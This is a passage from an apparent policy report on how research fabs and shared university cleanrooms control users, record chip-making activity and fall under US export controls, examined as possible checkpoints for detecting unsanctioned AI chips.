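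Moving wafers between cleanrooms would still be an awkward way to make a complicated chip. Each stepper's lens distorts the pattern slightly differently, so layers printed on two machines line up less well than layers printed on one. Each move would also increase the risk of contamination. Researchers would lose some of the freedom to change materials and recipes that brought them to a shared facility. The defence companies' fabs avoid these problems, but they are industrial plants with their own security rules.

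### Who controls what these lines make

Outside customers of a staff-run line almost never handle wafers. Indian academics who use SCL submit a layout file, usually under a funded research project or an agreement between institutions, and SCL's employees do the rest. IHP's customers receive finished dies. The staff of both lines know who the customer is, hold the complete design and decide how many wafers to start. Fraunhofer IPMS traces wafers on its 200 mm line with factory software, and NY Creates also tracks its work in progress. The same kinds of records would let an oversight regime place duties on a commercial foundry.

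Albany and imec are more complicated because many outsiders work on site. NY Creates has about 850 employees, but its *Q1 Update 2026 Annual Review* (2026) counts 3,000 people from industry, government and academia at the complex, so most of them probably work for somebody else. Imec's chief executive, quoted in European Interest's *EU launched NanoIC, its largest Chips Act pilot line*, says researchers there work side by side with staff from chipmakers, equipment suppliers, start-ups and universities. Some partners' engineers may well choose recipes or run tools themselves, but they come under contracts between large organisations, unlike a student who books two hours on an etcher.

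"Open access" also means something narrower at a pilot line than at a shared facility. FAMES invites proposals from start-ups, academics and large companies, but a committee from its 11 partner institutes reviews each one and chooses which to accept. IHP is probably the easiest of these lines for a stranger to use. Europractice (2026), which arranges chip production for universities and companies, offers IHP's processes to research partners and customers worldwide.

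The two US national laboratories, Sandia and Lincoln Laboratory, must meet additional security requirements as trusted suppliers of chips accredited by the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a US military agency. DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* requires accredited companies and laboratories to keep a chain of custody, prevent tampering and protect designs from reverse engineering. For certain military systems, chips custom-made for a specific military purpose must come from an accredited supplier. Both laboratories hold Category 1A accreditation, which covers design and manufacture. Commercial plants can earn it too. Semiconductor Digest reported that GlobalFoundries' factory in Malta, New York, did so after meeting requirements for security processes, equipment and oversight. NY Creates does not list this accreditation among its capabilities.

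These requirements protect the military's chips from spies and saboteurs, but they don't limit what a chip may compute. The two main technical checks that Basu describes test whether the lines in a customer's layout are wide enough and far enough apart to manufacture, and whether the layout matches the circuit diagram. A chip could pass both and still lack every safety feature that a future regime might demand. To enforce such a regime, the staff would also need to check the chip's function, which is hard to work out from the layout of millions of transistors alone. This would be easier at IHP for designs like Basilisk, whose makers published the source files so that anyone could verify the chip step by step.

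These lines therefore hold most of the public capacity for complex chips, and a private customer would have trouble using them to make unsanctioned chips in any quantity. There are few of them, their managers already keep the necessary records, and volume production tends to move to commercial foundries. IHP licensed its process to X-FAB, and MIT News' *Lincoln Laboratory transfers integrated circuit process to industry* reported that SkyWater took over a process from Lincoln Laboratory. Extending a rule on foundries to these sites would take little more than naming them.

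Ownership is a harder problem, because governments own or fund nearly all of these lines, and some value them because they don't depend on anyone else. India's government, for instance, has promised not to privatise SCL, according to Digital India's *Government of India to invest ₹4,500 crore for modernization of SCL Mohali*. A government could exempt its own laboratory from a rule it imposed on companies, and the secrecy around military chips would make the exemption hard for others to detect. Under an international agreement, foreign inspectors could probably enter a commercial foundry much more easily than the part of Sandia that makes chips for nuclear weapons.

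## Who may use a shared facility and what its staff can see

Because users of a shared facility run the machines themselves, its staff know less about each chip than the staff of a research fab do. The staff still learn who each user is, which materials the user brings and how long the user spends on each tool. An inspector looking for unsanctioned chips in a university cleanroom would have to start from that information.

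### Who comes in from outside

From October 2024 to September 2025, NNCI counted 3,922 users from outside its host institutions. Of these, 2,128 worked in industry, 1,442 came from other universities, colleges and schools, 308 worked for government, and 44 belonged to foreign institutions.

NNCI classifies users by their institution, so the last figure does not show how many were foreign nationals. A Chinese doctoral student at Stanford counts as a local user, and a German engineer at a Californian company counts as an industrial one. Over the network's ten years, users came from about 240 foreign institutions in 55 countries.

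Some facilities have stricter rules. According to *How do I become a CNS User?*, Harvard's Center for Nanoscale Systems admits only people whose institution is based in the United States. Yet NNCI listed 1.3% of the centre's 621 outside users, or about eight people, under foreign institutions. The centre may have made exceptions or introduced the restriction later.

NNCI also publishes the names of the outside institutions, but it left out 139 companies because their contracts with a site required anonymity. If none of them also appears on the public list, they make up about one in seven of the companies that used the network. An inspector with access to the site's records could still identify them, because the site signs a contract with each company, trains its employees and sends it bills.

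### Applying and signing a contract

A new project usually begins with a conversation about whether the facility can do the work. NNCI's *Becoming a User* says that a site may want a brief written statement of work, and that most projects can start within weeks. At Cornell, applicants first discuss feasibility with a manager and can join a weekly call with the technical staff. They then submit a proposal and, once Cornell approves it, a purchase order, according to NNCI's *Cornell Nanoscale Science and Technology Facility (CNF)*.

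At Harvard's Center for Nanoscale Systems, a technical staff member reviews an outsider's proposal, normally within 24 to 48 hours, to decide whether the centre has the right equipment. The *CNS User Manual* (2013) required enough detail to understand the project's "laboratory requirements and safety consequences". A reviewer can judge both without knowing what a circuit will compute. The reviewer needs to know that the user wants to etch silicon with chlorine, for example, but not whether the etched lines will belong to a memory or a processor.

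Facilities differ in how much detail they ask applicants for. The University of Nebraska requires no formal proposal, according to the Nebraska Nanoscale Facility's *Become a User of NNF*. The University of Alabama asks for about two pages. CNR's *User Access / Project Request Form* requires a picture of every process step, a cross-section of the structure and its smallest dimension. An experienced engineer could tell from these details how the user plans to build a transistor. But a cross-section does not show how thousands of transistors connect, and the same transistors could form a sensor, a memory or a processor.

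The outsider's employer or university then signs a contract. Harvard requires a purchase order and a memorandum signed by someone with authority to bind the institution, which normally excludes both the user and the professor in charge. The Stanford Nanofabrication Facility's *Service Center Agreement* (2019) requires companies that use the cleanroom to carry liability insurance of at least $1 million per occurrence, describe their planned use for approval, and report significant changes. The facility's contract for non-profit institutions, also issued in 2019, similarly requires a written description of the project, and users must show current identification from their institution.

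Stanford's other main facility, the Stanford Nano Shared Facilities, first requires an agreement and purchase order with the user's institution, according to its *External Users* page. The user then sets up an account, takes a safety course and trains on the instruments. In Albany, NY Creates' *Policy for Access to Academic Shared Use Labs by External Users* also requires a contract with the user's employer, and the user's supervisor must request access to particular laboratories and tools.

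These contracts mainly settle who pays and who is liable if something goes wrong. They also tie almost every outside user to an identifiable organisation, which would help an inspector far more than a two-page project description.

### Training, materials and machine time

Every user who works on site takes safety training. Harvard's online orientation lasts about an hour. To work in its main cleanroom, users must also pass a quiz and attend an orientation there, according to the Center for Nanoscale Systems' *User Info*. They then take introductory classes in areas such as lithography and etching, and staff watch them operate a tool before letting them use it alone. Experience with the same model at another university does not count. The centre therefore has a record of which machines each user knows how to operate, and its staff have met each user.

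Users enter Harvard's laboratories with a card or an iris scan, and cameras cover most of the rooms. Users may not share their accounts or cards. A first violation brings a three-week suspension, a second brings a three-month suspension, and a third can end access permanently. The rule protects people from untrained colleagues and makes the records more reliable, because the person named in the log is probably the one who used the machine.

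New materials get a separate review. The Stanford Nanofabrication Facility (SNF) says a committee considers safety first and then the possible effects on other people's research. The facility's *InSe into SNF* (2020) records a user's request to bring in indium selenide, a semiconductor that can form sheets a few atoms thick. The committee approved the request on condition that the user collected the waste separately, and it listed the four tools involved: a machine for spreading resist, a laser writer, an evaporator and an etcher.

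The University of Washington's nanofabrication facility (WNF) reviews new materials and significant process changes because they could affect the equipment and other users' results (*New Process/ New Material Request Approval Process*, 2020). The University of Utah's Nanofab also reviews wafers that a user has partly processed elsewhere, since they might carry contamination.

Because the job of such committees is to protect the furnaces and the people, they would pay less attention to a silicon processor than to one made from a new material. Silicon, silicon dioxide and aluminium are among the most familiar substances in a cleanroom, whereas the carbon nanotubes in MIT's processor would raise questions about contamination and safety, even though that processor is less capable.

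Users can book a tool once they have qualified on it. At Stanford, the NEMO software keeps a machine locked until a qualified user switches it on, which is also when charges begin. Stanford therefore knows who used which machine, for how long and at whose expense. Harvard has a similar system, and its users must also note any faults in a log. The technical staff read the logs to check how well the tools are working, while the billing office ignores them. These facilities have project descriptions, materials requests, machine logs and invoices, but no one there appears to have the job of combining them to work out what a user is making.

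### Questions about purpose

A few rules concern the purpose of a project. Stanford's contract for companies prohibits developing materials for military systems or missiles, as well as any work subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules on exporting weapons and related technology. These bans depend on a product's intended use and legal category, not its computing power, so a prototype AI processor for civilian customers would not normally violate them.

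Utah's criteria are broader. Staff at the Utah Nanofab consider whether using a new material is safe, lawful and responsible, according to the facility's *New Material Use (NMU) Request*. The last criterion seems to let them refuse a request that troubles them, although they review only the material, not the finished device.

NIST has also considered what a project is for. According to its *How to Become a Facility User* (2012), the agency reviewed each project for safety and feasibility, then checked that it suited NIST's mission. That mission includes making American industry more competitive, so the check would have been more likely to favour a new AI chip than to exclude it.

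None of these facilities' published rules require applicants to say what a circuit will compute, how many transistors it will have or whether it will include any safety feature. Reviewers mainly consider hazards, contamination, technical feasibility and whether there is a reliable source of payment. European and Japanese facilities might ask different questions, but they have the same practical reasons to focus on these things.

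The feasibility review could still expose an odd project. An engineer who read a proposal for a 200-step silicon process would probably ask why the applicant did not send the design to a foundry, which would be cheaper and far more likely to succeed. Testing a new kind of transistor might be a good reason. Without a good reason, the staff would have grounds to doubt the proposal, even though no rule required them to look for unsanctioned chips.

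### Remote jobs and secret results

Some clients work remotely and never enter the cleanroom. They pay for both the machine and the time of the staff who do the work. Harvard lets people who use only this service skip the safety orientation. NNF, the nanofabrication facility at North Carolina State University, says its staff hold a meeting to review the process and then send the client a quotation covering the time, cost, goals and deliverables.

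When a facility's staff do remote work for a client, they handle the wafers and know how many there are, as foundry employees do. If they carry out the whole process flow, they also see every layer of the circuit. But many remote jobs are a single step, such as adding a metal film to wafers the client has patterned elsewhere, and an employee who does that step may learn little about the rest of the chip.

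Facilities differ in how they handle proprietary work, in which the client keeps the results secret. Stanford does not allow its cleanroom staff to sign secrecy agreements about work there. The Stanford Nano Shared Facilities' *SNSF External User FAQs* page gives the same rule and adds that the facility cannot work with a company that insists on one. A company may still keep its inventions and decide not to publish. Since Stanford accepts no duty of confidentiality, a company has a good commercial reason to tell the staff only what the contract and safety rules require.

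NIST has separate agreements for open and proprietary projects. In an open project, the processes and results may become public, and the users intend to publish. In a proprietary project, the client's own people must do all the work. This protects the client's secrets but gives NIST's staff less direct knowledge of the project than they would have of an open one.

The colleges of nanoscale science and engineering in Albany say they control access to their cleanrooms to prevent injuries, damage to equipment and breaches of non-disclosure agreements (CNSE, 2023). A rule requiring facilities to report on their users' chips would conflict with such agreements unless the law overrode them. Stanford would have fewer agreements to breach, but it could also report less about what a company's chip was for.

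### Peer review at the Department of Energy's centres

The US Department of Energy has five nanoscale science research centres at its national laboratories, where applicants compete for access by submitting scientific proposals. The Center for Functional Nanomaterials at Brookhaven National Laboratory uses peer review to allocate access for all projects, and an external panel evaluates standard proposals.

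The Molecular Foundry in Berkeley, California, is another of the five and, despite its name, does not make chips to order. Outside experts in the relevant field review each proposal, and applicants must set out a clear scope of work for every part of the centre they want to use, according to the Molecular Foundry's *Determine Lead Facility*. A standard project lasts 12 months. At the Center for Integrated Nanotechnologies in New Mexico, it lasts 18 months, and delays in negotiating a contract do not extend it, according to CINT's *User Agreements*. DOE also requires a signed agreement covering outsiders' work at its user facilities, according to Berkeley Lab's policy.

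DOE centres learn more about a project's purpose because they use peer review. A university that charges by the hour can accept almost any safe project its machines can handle, but a DOE applicant has to convince expert reviewers that the work deserves scarce time at the facility. The reviewers would probably reject a plan to make ordinary processors because it offered no new science, but they might well welcome a new transistor for AI hardware.

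The reviewers judge scientific value, not whether a chip could evade a safety rule. They also see only the proposal. Whether the wafers match it depends on the user's honesty and on what the centre's staff notice during the work. Peer review would be a useful model for a regime that wanted facilities to consider purpose, but someone would have to add a question about evading safety rules and check the answer.

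### How a long circuit project would look

A project to make a complex circuit would leave an unusual record, but if it made only one lot of wafers, its hours alone might not distinguish it from ordinary thesis work. A lot of 25 wafers would take the 400 facility hours assumed earlier, about five times what the average user spends in a year. But that average includes people who came for one afternoon at a microscope. At Harvard, users from the university itself averaged 138 hours, and a doctoral student who makes devices could easily spend several hundred.

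Developing the process would take much longer. The recent one-bit processor in molybdenum disulfide required about 130 batches. At only 40 hours each, they would have taken 5,200 hours, or 66 times what the average user spends in the facility in a year. That is more than two people working full time for a year, and any facility manager would know about them.

Hours are also a better measure of use than invoices. Stanford's cleanroom has a "soft cap" that reduces charges for heavy use, so a user's bill may not rise in proportion to their hours. NNCI told its sites to report hours above such a cap even when they didn't charge for them.

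The order in which a user visits the machines would reveal more. The indium selenide project at Stanford involved four tools. A 20-layer silicon circuit would need many more, and its maker would cycle through lithography, etching, cleaning, and a furnace or deposition tool for layer after layer. Facilities already record machine use for billing, so a simple program could search for this pattern.

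Such a search would also find people who use long processes to make other things, such as lasers, pressure sensors or quantum devices. If it picked out 1% of NNCI's 15,263 users, someone would have to check about 150 people, probably all with legitimate projects. The logs of one site would not always be enough, either. NNCI knew that about 50 companies, agencies and other organisations had used more than one of its sites, but could not tell whether they had used them for the same projects.

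Masks offer more direct evidence because they contain the circuit's pattern. The Berkeley students' chip needed four, while a circuit with 20 patterned layers would need about 20. Cornell makes masks in its own facility, so an order of that size should appear in its records. If a user buys masks from an outside company, that company has the order instead. A laser writer can draw the pattern without a mask, in which case the equivalent evidence is the file on the machine. An engineer could probably tell from such files whether a design was a sensor array or a large block of digital logic. Working out exactly what the logic did would take far longer, and none of the facilities' published rules provides for it.

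Technicians are the people most likely to notice a large project. Cornell has 19 technical staff for just over 1,100 users a year, or about 60 users each. Only about 400 people use the facility in a typical month. Stanford holds a meeting every two weeks at which staff and experienced users help others plan their processes. Someone developing a 200-step flow would often need such help, if only because machines break down and recipes drift.

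Safety rules also mean that much of the work happens when other people are around. Harvard supplies its cleanroom with toxic gases only from 6 am to 10 pm on working days. These include chlorine and hydrogen bromide for etching silicon, silane for depositing it, and phosphine and diborane for doping it. This safety restriction would also make a long silicon project hard to overlook.

Staff would therefore probably notice the effort within a few months. They would have much less reason to think anything was wrong, because research cleanrooms are meant for difficult projects with many layers, and NSF explicitly supports work on AI hardware. For staff to report unsanctioned chips, the rules would have to specify which circuits counted and require users to disclose enough of the design for staff to check.

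### Research security since 2025

American research agencies have become more concerned about foreign governments acquiring sensitive work. Their measures, usually called research security, deal mainly with people's nationality, employers and funding.

NSF announced its new network of shared facilities as an open-access programme and did not mention research security. However, its call requires universities that compete for the money to follow the agency's general rules for proposals. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, those rules require the senior researchers on a grant to take research security training and to certify that they do not belong to a "malign foreign talent recruitment program", a scheme through which certain foreign governments pay for access to research. These conditions would do little to screen users, because they apply to the people who run a funded project, and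 a visitor who books an etcher is not normally one of them.

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with some exceptions, from non-public areas of the three nuclear weapons laboratories starting in April 2025. Two of them, Los Alamos and Sandia, jointly run the Center for Integrated Nanotechnologies. Depending on which of the centre's buildings the ban covers, it may exclude some scientists whose proposals would have passed peer review.

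Citizenship already affected access to NIST's cleanroom before 2025. In 2020, NIST took about four weeks to issue a badge to most outside users, but the time varied by nationality. Further limits on foreign nationals at NIST would also take effect at the badge stage, before the person used any equipment.

A user's nationality is a poor substitute for information about the chip. A ban on certain foreign visitors would not affect an American company that made an unsanctioned processor, and it would exclude many foreign students whose devices could not run any AI system. Stanford's contract with companies describes its cleanroom as an open laboratory with many foreign staff and students, and forbids companies to bring in export-controlled items. These terms reflect the US rules on deemed exports, under which showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as exporting it.

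## What export controls cover inside a research cleanroom

The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods, software and technical knowledge that have civilian uses but could also help a foreign military. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. Weapons come under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department runs.

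Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Part 734*, as it stood in August 2026, nearly everything in the United States is "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations), including every etcher, wafer and finished chip on a campus. This status puts them under BIS's jurisdiction, but under BIS's *Part 736* people can act without a licence unless the regulations affirmatively require one. The requirements that matter in a cleanroom concern equipment, technology (the knowledge needed to develop, make or use something), the people and organisations that receive either, and the intended end use.

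### Machines and other physical items

BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of goods and technology, divided into numbered entries. It labels everything else under its jurisdiction "EAR99", and these items can usually go abroad without a licence. A listed machine needs a licence only for certain destinations. The control applies when the machine leaves the country, so a university needs no export licence to own a stepper or let a foreign student work beside it.

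The strictest equipment controls cover machines more advanced than those in most shared facilities. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes that Japan put "ArF-wet" lithography equipment on its control list for all destinations in July 2023, and that the Netherlands followed in September 2024. These machines shine 193 nm light through a film of water, while the university steppers described earlier use longer wavelengths. But some electron-beam writers may be on the list, so a facility has to classify each tool before selling it abroad.

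### The fundamental research exclusion

Most university research falls outside the EAR under section 734.8, the fundamental research exclusion. The section defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and on which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. Technology or software that arises from such research, and that the researchers intend to publish, is not subject to the EAR, so a research group can share it among its members without checking their nationalities.

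Some delay or review before publication is allowed. A university can briefly hold back a paper to protect a patent, and a sponsor can check that the paper does not reveal the sponsor's own secrets. Scientists at a federally funded research centre, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, can submit their papers to the centre's review system. But if a sponsor can forbid publication, the results do not qualify as fundamental research while that restriction lasts.

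Proprietary work therefore falls outside the exclusion. Once a researcher or company decides to keep a result secret, that result becomes subject to the EAR. This matters most for the roughly 800 companies that use the American network, since many of them are developing products. Stanford's refusal to sign secrecy agreements also keeps the facility's staff free of the restrictions that would put a project outside the exclusion.

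The fundamental research exclusion also does not cover information that a project receives under restriction. If a research group uses a toolmaker's confidential etching recipe to make a new transistor, the group's own findings can qualify as fundamental research, but using the recipe in research does not exempt it. The same is true of a confidential process design kit from a commercial foundry. IHP's kit raises no such problem because anyone can download it, and the EAR does not cover published technology.

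The research exclusion does not cover physical items. A doctoral student may publish the complete layout of a chip without a licence, but mailing the chip to a colleague abroad is an export. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* warns researchers that the exclusion does not cover controlled equipment, collaboration with listed parties, or research outside the United States. Section 734.8 does not currently rule out research abroad, although ITAR limits its own version of the exclusion to American institutions. Universities have to comply with both sets of rules, so their guidance often follows the stricter one.

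Berkeley Lab's *Fundamental Research Exclusion Exemption* adds that a project must not have accepted citizenship-based limits on who may join the team. Part 734 is a little less strict, since government-funded research can still qualify once the researchers have satisfied any security controls and are free to publish. Even so, a facility that agreed to keep foreigners off a project for security reasons could bring the project's results under export law, when they would have been exempt if the project had stayed open.

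A separate exclusion covers information that an academic institution releases in a catalogue course or its associated teaching laboratory, such as Berkeley's student transistor course. Most of what a person needs to know to make a simple silicon chip is available in courses, textbooks, patents and the recipes that facilities post online, and is therefore outside the EAR.

### What a foreign user may learn

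The deemed export rule applies only to releases of controlled technology to a "foreign person", a term that excludes American citizens, permanent residents and certain protected people, such as refugees. Technology can be released through conversation, documents or visual inspection, but an inspection counts only if it reveals the technology. Seeing a finished wafer on a bench would rarely reveal the process used to make it.

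The regulation treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, although BIS's web page *Deemed Exports* refers to the person's "country or countries of nationality". Under the regulation, a scientist born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen would count as Canadian. The web page also lists universities among the typical holders of deemed export licences.

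Running a machine does not usually involve "use" technology in the legal sense. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*, in its August 2026 text, defines "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. The agency's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, archived in 2013, explained that information must cover all six activities to count as "use" technology, and the current definition still joins them with "and". Teaching a student to load a wafer and choose an etching recipe covers only operation.

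Some entries on the control list, however, name individual activities instead of "use" as a whole, so staff have to look up the entry for each machine. If an entry named only operation, an operating lesson could be enough to trigger the control. A facility's technicians are more likely than its users to learn all six activities, because they install and repair the machines, often with the manufacturer's confidential manuals.

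University guidance tends to be more cautious than the six-part definition of "use". *Deemed Export*, from SLAC, the national laboratory that Stanford runs, counts hands-on training as a release if it involves "use" technology for controlled equipment. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* explains that the rule exists because working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information. Both are compatible with the six-part test, but a reader who missed the technical meaning of "use" might conclude that every training session needs a licence.

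The six-part test also protects less than it seems to. A process flow describes how to make a chip as well as how to run the machines, so it can legally count as "production" technology, which the test does not cover. *Classification Details* reproduces one entry that covers technology for developing or producing high electron mobility transistors (HEMTs), fast devices that researchers use in radio equipment. Teaching someone a confidential HEMT process could therefore require a licence even if the person never learned how to repair the etcher.

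The strictest recent controls mostly do not apply to deemed exports. Section 742.6, as reproduced in the eCFR, expressly excludes deemed exports from the licence requirement for the most advanced chip-making tools and their technology. The National Law Review reports a similar exclusion from the regional stability controls on advanced computing chips. Other controls on the same items may still apply, especially for citizens of Iran and other heavily sanctioned countries.

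In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added a few deemed export requirements, including some for the development or production of integrated circuits with gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel on every side. University groups also build these transistors, usually a few at a time. An openly published project can still rely on the fundamental research exclusion, so the new requirements mainly affect company work and confidential collaborations.

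### The rules on advanced chips since 2022

The United States began its current campaign against Chinese access to advanced chips with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which restricted exports of powerful chips, computers containing them and the equipment for making them. BIS justified the rule by the chips' role in military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. A year later it revised the chip controls in a rule of the same name (2023) and the equipment controls in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). It refined both again in December 2024 in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*.

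Since 2023, the main threshold for a controlled AI chip has been a "total processing performance" of 4,800. A chip's score is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. MIT's RV16X-NANO worked on 16-bit numbers and ran at 10 kHz. If it completed one operation per clock cycle, its score would be 0.00000016, about one 30-billionth of the threshold. No chip that a university is known to have made in its own cleanroom comes close to the threshold.

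Other rules depend on how the recipient will use an item. Section 744.23 of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations, *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, requires a licence for otherwise uncontrolled items if the exporter knows they will go to certain end uses. One is the development or production of chips at a plant that makes "advanced-node" circuits in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Knowledge includes awareness that such a use is highly probable, and BIS can infer it when someone deliberately avoids finding out.

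This could apply to a university that sold an old etcher to a Chinese chipmaker or sent wafers there for processing. Berkeley Lab tells its staff to be careful with advanced chips, process design kits and chip-making hardware, and to contact the export office if their work involves China, Hong Kong, Macau or certain other countries. That advice concerns foreign collaboration, so someone who spends a year making circuits in a local cleanroom for local use would have no reason to contact the office.

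The definition of an advanced-node circuit suits factories better than laboratories. It covers logic circuits at the 16/14 nm node or below, and also any logic circuit with "non-planar" transistors of any size. A university that wired a few dozen of Berkeley's early FinFETs into a working circuit would meet the second condition, although the circuit would be far less capable than an old commercial chip. A processor with flat 2 µm transistors would meet neither condition. The rule also requires "production" at the plant, and BIS might not count a handful of experimental devices.

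According to the National Law Review, each building on a company campus counts as a separate facility, but one restricted production line brings its whole building under the controls. If BIS applied the same approach to universities, the controls could cover a Chinese teaching laboratory because an advanced research line operated in the same building.

Section 744.6 controls what Americans do, even with items that are not subject to the EAR. Under eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, an American needs a licence to ship or service foreign-made equipment for an advanced-node plant whose owner is headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Administrative work is exempt, and so is information that qualifies as published or as fundamental research. People working for companies based in the United States or many allied countries are also exempt, unless a company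 from an embargoed country or Macau owns a majority of their employer. The text does not specify whether a university counts as a company.

For this section, a "U.S. person" includes anyone physically in the United States. A Chinese student at Stanford therefore counts as a foreign person when taught a controlled process, but as a U.S. person when arranging repairs for a chip plant in China. A professor who spent a sabbatical servicing tools at such a plant would also need to check the rule. A public lecture there on a published result would not normally be a problem.

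### The foundry rule and its transistor count

According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, BIS's October 2023 rule introduced red flags and extra checks to help foundries recognise restricted designs that customers send them. The foundry due-diligence rule of January 2025 went further by presuming that a logic chip a foundry exports is a restricted data-centre processor, until someone shows otherwise, if it is made at the 16/14 nm node or below or with non-planar transistors.

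An approved or authorised designer can overcome the presumption by vouching for the chip's performance. If the foundry or an approved packaging company packages the chip outside Macau and the embargoed countries, it can also overcome the presumption by attesting that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI accelerators use, the limit is due to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

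The estimated transistor count for each die is its area multiplied by the transistor density that the manufacturing process allows, and the total includes only dies made with advanced processes. This measure is practical because a foundry always knows the size of the die and the process it used, while working out how fast a chip can calculate requires detailed knowledge of the design. The count is only a rough guide to danger, since a large chip may do something harmless.

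A shared facility does not fit the rule neatly. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a "front-end fabricator" as a company that provides services for creating circuits on a wafer, such as lithography, etching and deposition. A user who books an etcher does the fabrication personally. Fabrication that staff carry out for remote users seems closer to the definition, although a university is not normally a company.

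The point has little practical effect at present. The presumption does not cover the planar circuits that university cleanrooms usually make, or the 65 nm designs that Albany offers to make for customers. It might cover a university FinFET circuit, but such a circuit could not come close to the transistor limit for a single package. That limit is more than four times the 7 billion transistors that an average shared facility might make in a year, by the earlier estimate.

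### What has changed since January 2025

In August 2026 the regulations still contained the terms that the foundry rule depends on, but they also contained some surrounding rules that BIS was not enforcing. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the new requirements of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that it had issued that January. More than a year later, Part 734 still contained that rule's provision on the weights of AI models, the numbers a model learns in training.

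Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* reports that some companies then thought an older licence requirement had also ended. On 31 May 2026 BIS clarified that the requirement still applied to advanced chips for overseas subsidiaries of companies based in Macau or the embargoed countries. This would matter to a university that sent such chips to a foreign partner, but few universities have any except those they bought.

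Another change may affect more routine shipments. In September 2025 BIS extended restrictions on listed foreign organisations to companies at least half-owned by them, then suspended the extension until 9 November 2026. The ownership of an unlisted recipient matters less during the suspension. If the extension resumes on schedule, a university will have to find out who owns a foreign company before sending it even a simple chip.

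None of these changes created a licence for making chips in the United States.

### A citizen who makes a processor for use at home

An American citizen who designs a simple silicon processor, makes it in a shared facility and installs it in a computer at home needs no licence under the EAR. The chip is subject to the EAR as soon as it exists, but nothing has left the country and no foreign person has received controlled technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security also states that passing technology to someone in the United States who is not a foreign person is not an export. The rules on "in-country transfers" don't apply either, because the EAR uses that term only for changes of user or use within a foreign country.

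There are narrow exceptions. The restrictions on U.S. persons forbid work that a person knows may assist certain weapons programmes, and a BIS order can limit what a particular person may do. If a foreign staff member helped with the chip, the facility would also have to consider deemed exports, though a simple silicon process is probably in the public domain.

Even if the same citizen somehow made a much more powerful chip, such as an accelerator with 100 billion transistors, and kept it in Ohio, the export rules would still not require a licence to make or run it. They would apply if the owner later sent it abroad. A government that relied on export law to find unsanctioned chips would therefore miss those made and used within the country, however capable they were.

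### A foreign student who learns a controlled process

If a Chinese doctoral student at an American university learns to make HEMTs from a catalogue course or published papers, the technology is outside the EAR. A better process that the research group invents and intends to publish is also outside the EAR. Learning to operate the tools would not normally require a licence by itself.

The answer changes if the group uses a company's confidential HEMT process. That process did not come from the group's research, and the group's plan to publish its own results does not make the process public. If the process matches an entry on the control list, the university probably needs a licence before anyone teaches it to the student. The classification depends on technical details such as the transistors' operating frequency.

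Students from many other countries may qualify for TSR, an exception to the licence requirement. The entry allows this exception if the recipient first gives a written assurance about further transfers. China is not an eligible country. Two foreign students might therefore need different permissions to learn the same recipe, while an American student would need none.

The deemed export rule works reasonably well as a control on knowledge, but it has little to do with how powerful a chip is. A three-transistor HEMT amplifier may contain controlled technology, while a digital processor made by a published silicon process contains none. A list of deemed export licences would therefore be almost no help in finding unsanctioned AI chips.

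### Chips posted to a listed organisation abroad

In the third case, a university researcher posts finished chips to a foreign organisation on the Entity List, which names organisations that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy. This is an export even if the chips are free samples. Section 744.16 of the BIS *Control Policy* (2024) sets out the licence requirements for listed organisations, and each entry on the list specifies which items need a licence. Most entries require one for everything subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), including a student's test chip.

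The recipient alone triggers the licence requirement, regardless of the student having published the design or the chip performing worse than one costing a dollar. If the researcher sent the same chip to an unlisted university in Germany, it would probably be EAR99 and need no licence.

The rule can also apply to chips made in foreign cleanrooms. For certain listed organisations, the United States claims jurisdiction over foreign-made items if an essential machine in the plant, including one used for testing, is based on specified American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security applies this to both finished and unfinished wafers. A Swedish or French shared facility with an American-designed etcher might therefore need a US licence to send its wafers to such an organisation, even if no part of them had ever been in the United States.

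### Cases that reached a penalty

The third case closely resembles one that BIS settled with the University of Massachusetts Lowell in 2013. The university sent equipment for studying the atmosphere to Pakistan's space agency, SUPARCO. The equipment was EAR99, so most foreign recipients could have received it without a licence, but SUPARCO was on the Entity List. BIS imposed a $100,000 penalty but suspended it for two years, on condition that the university committed no further violations.

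In a more serious case in 2019, a federal jury in Los Angeles convicted Yi-Chi Shih, an electrical engineer and adjunct professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, of offences that included illegally exporting microwave chips to China. Such chips can be used in radar and missile guidance. Shih had been president of the Chinese company that received them, which BIS put on the Entity List in 2014. In 2021 a judge sentenced him to 63 months in prison.

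An American foundry, not a university cleanroom, made Shih's chips. According to prosecutors, an associate of his posed as a domestic customer. The foundry had the design and the wafer count, but false information about where the chips were going. A regime that relies on foundries would have the same weakness, so their records are useful evidence only if someone also checks the customers.

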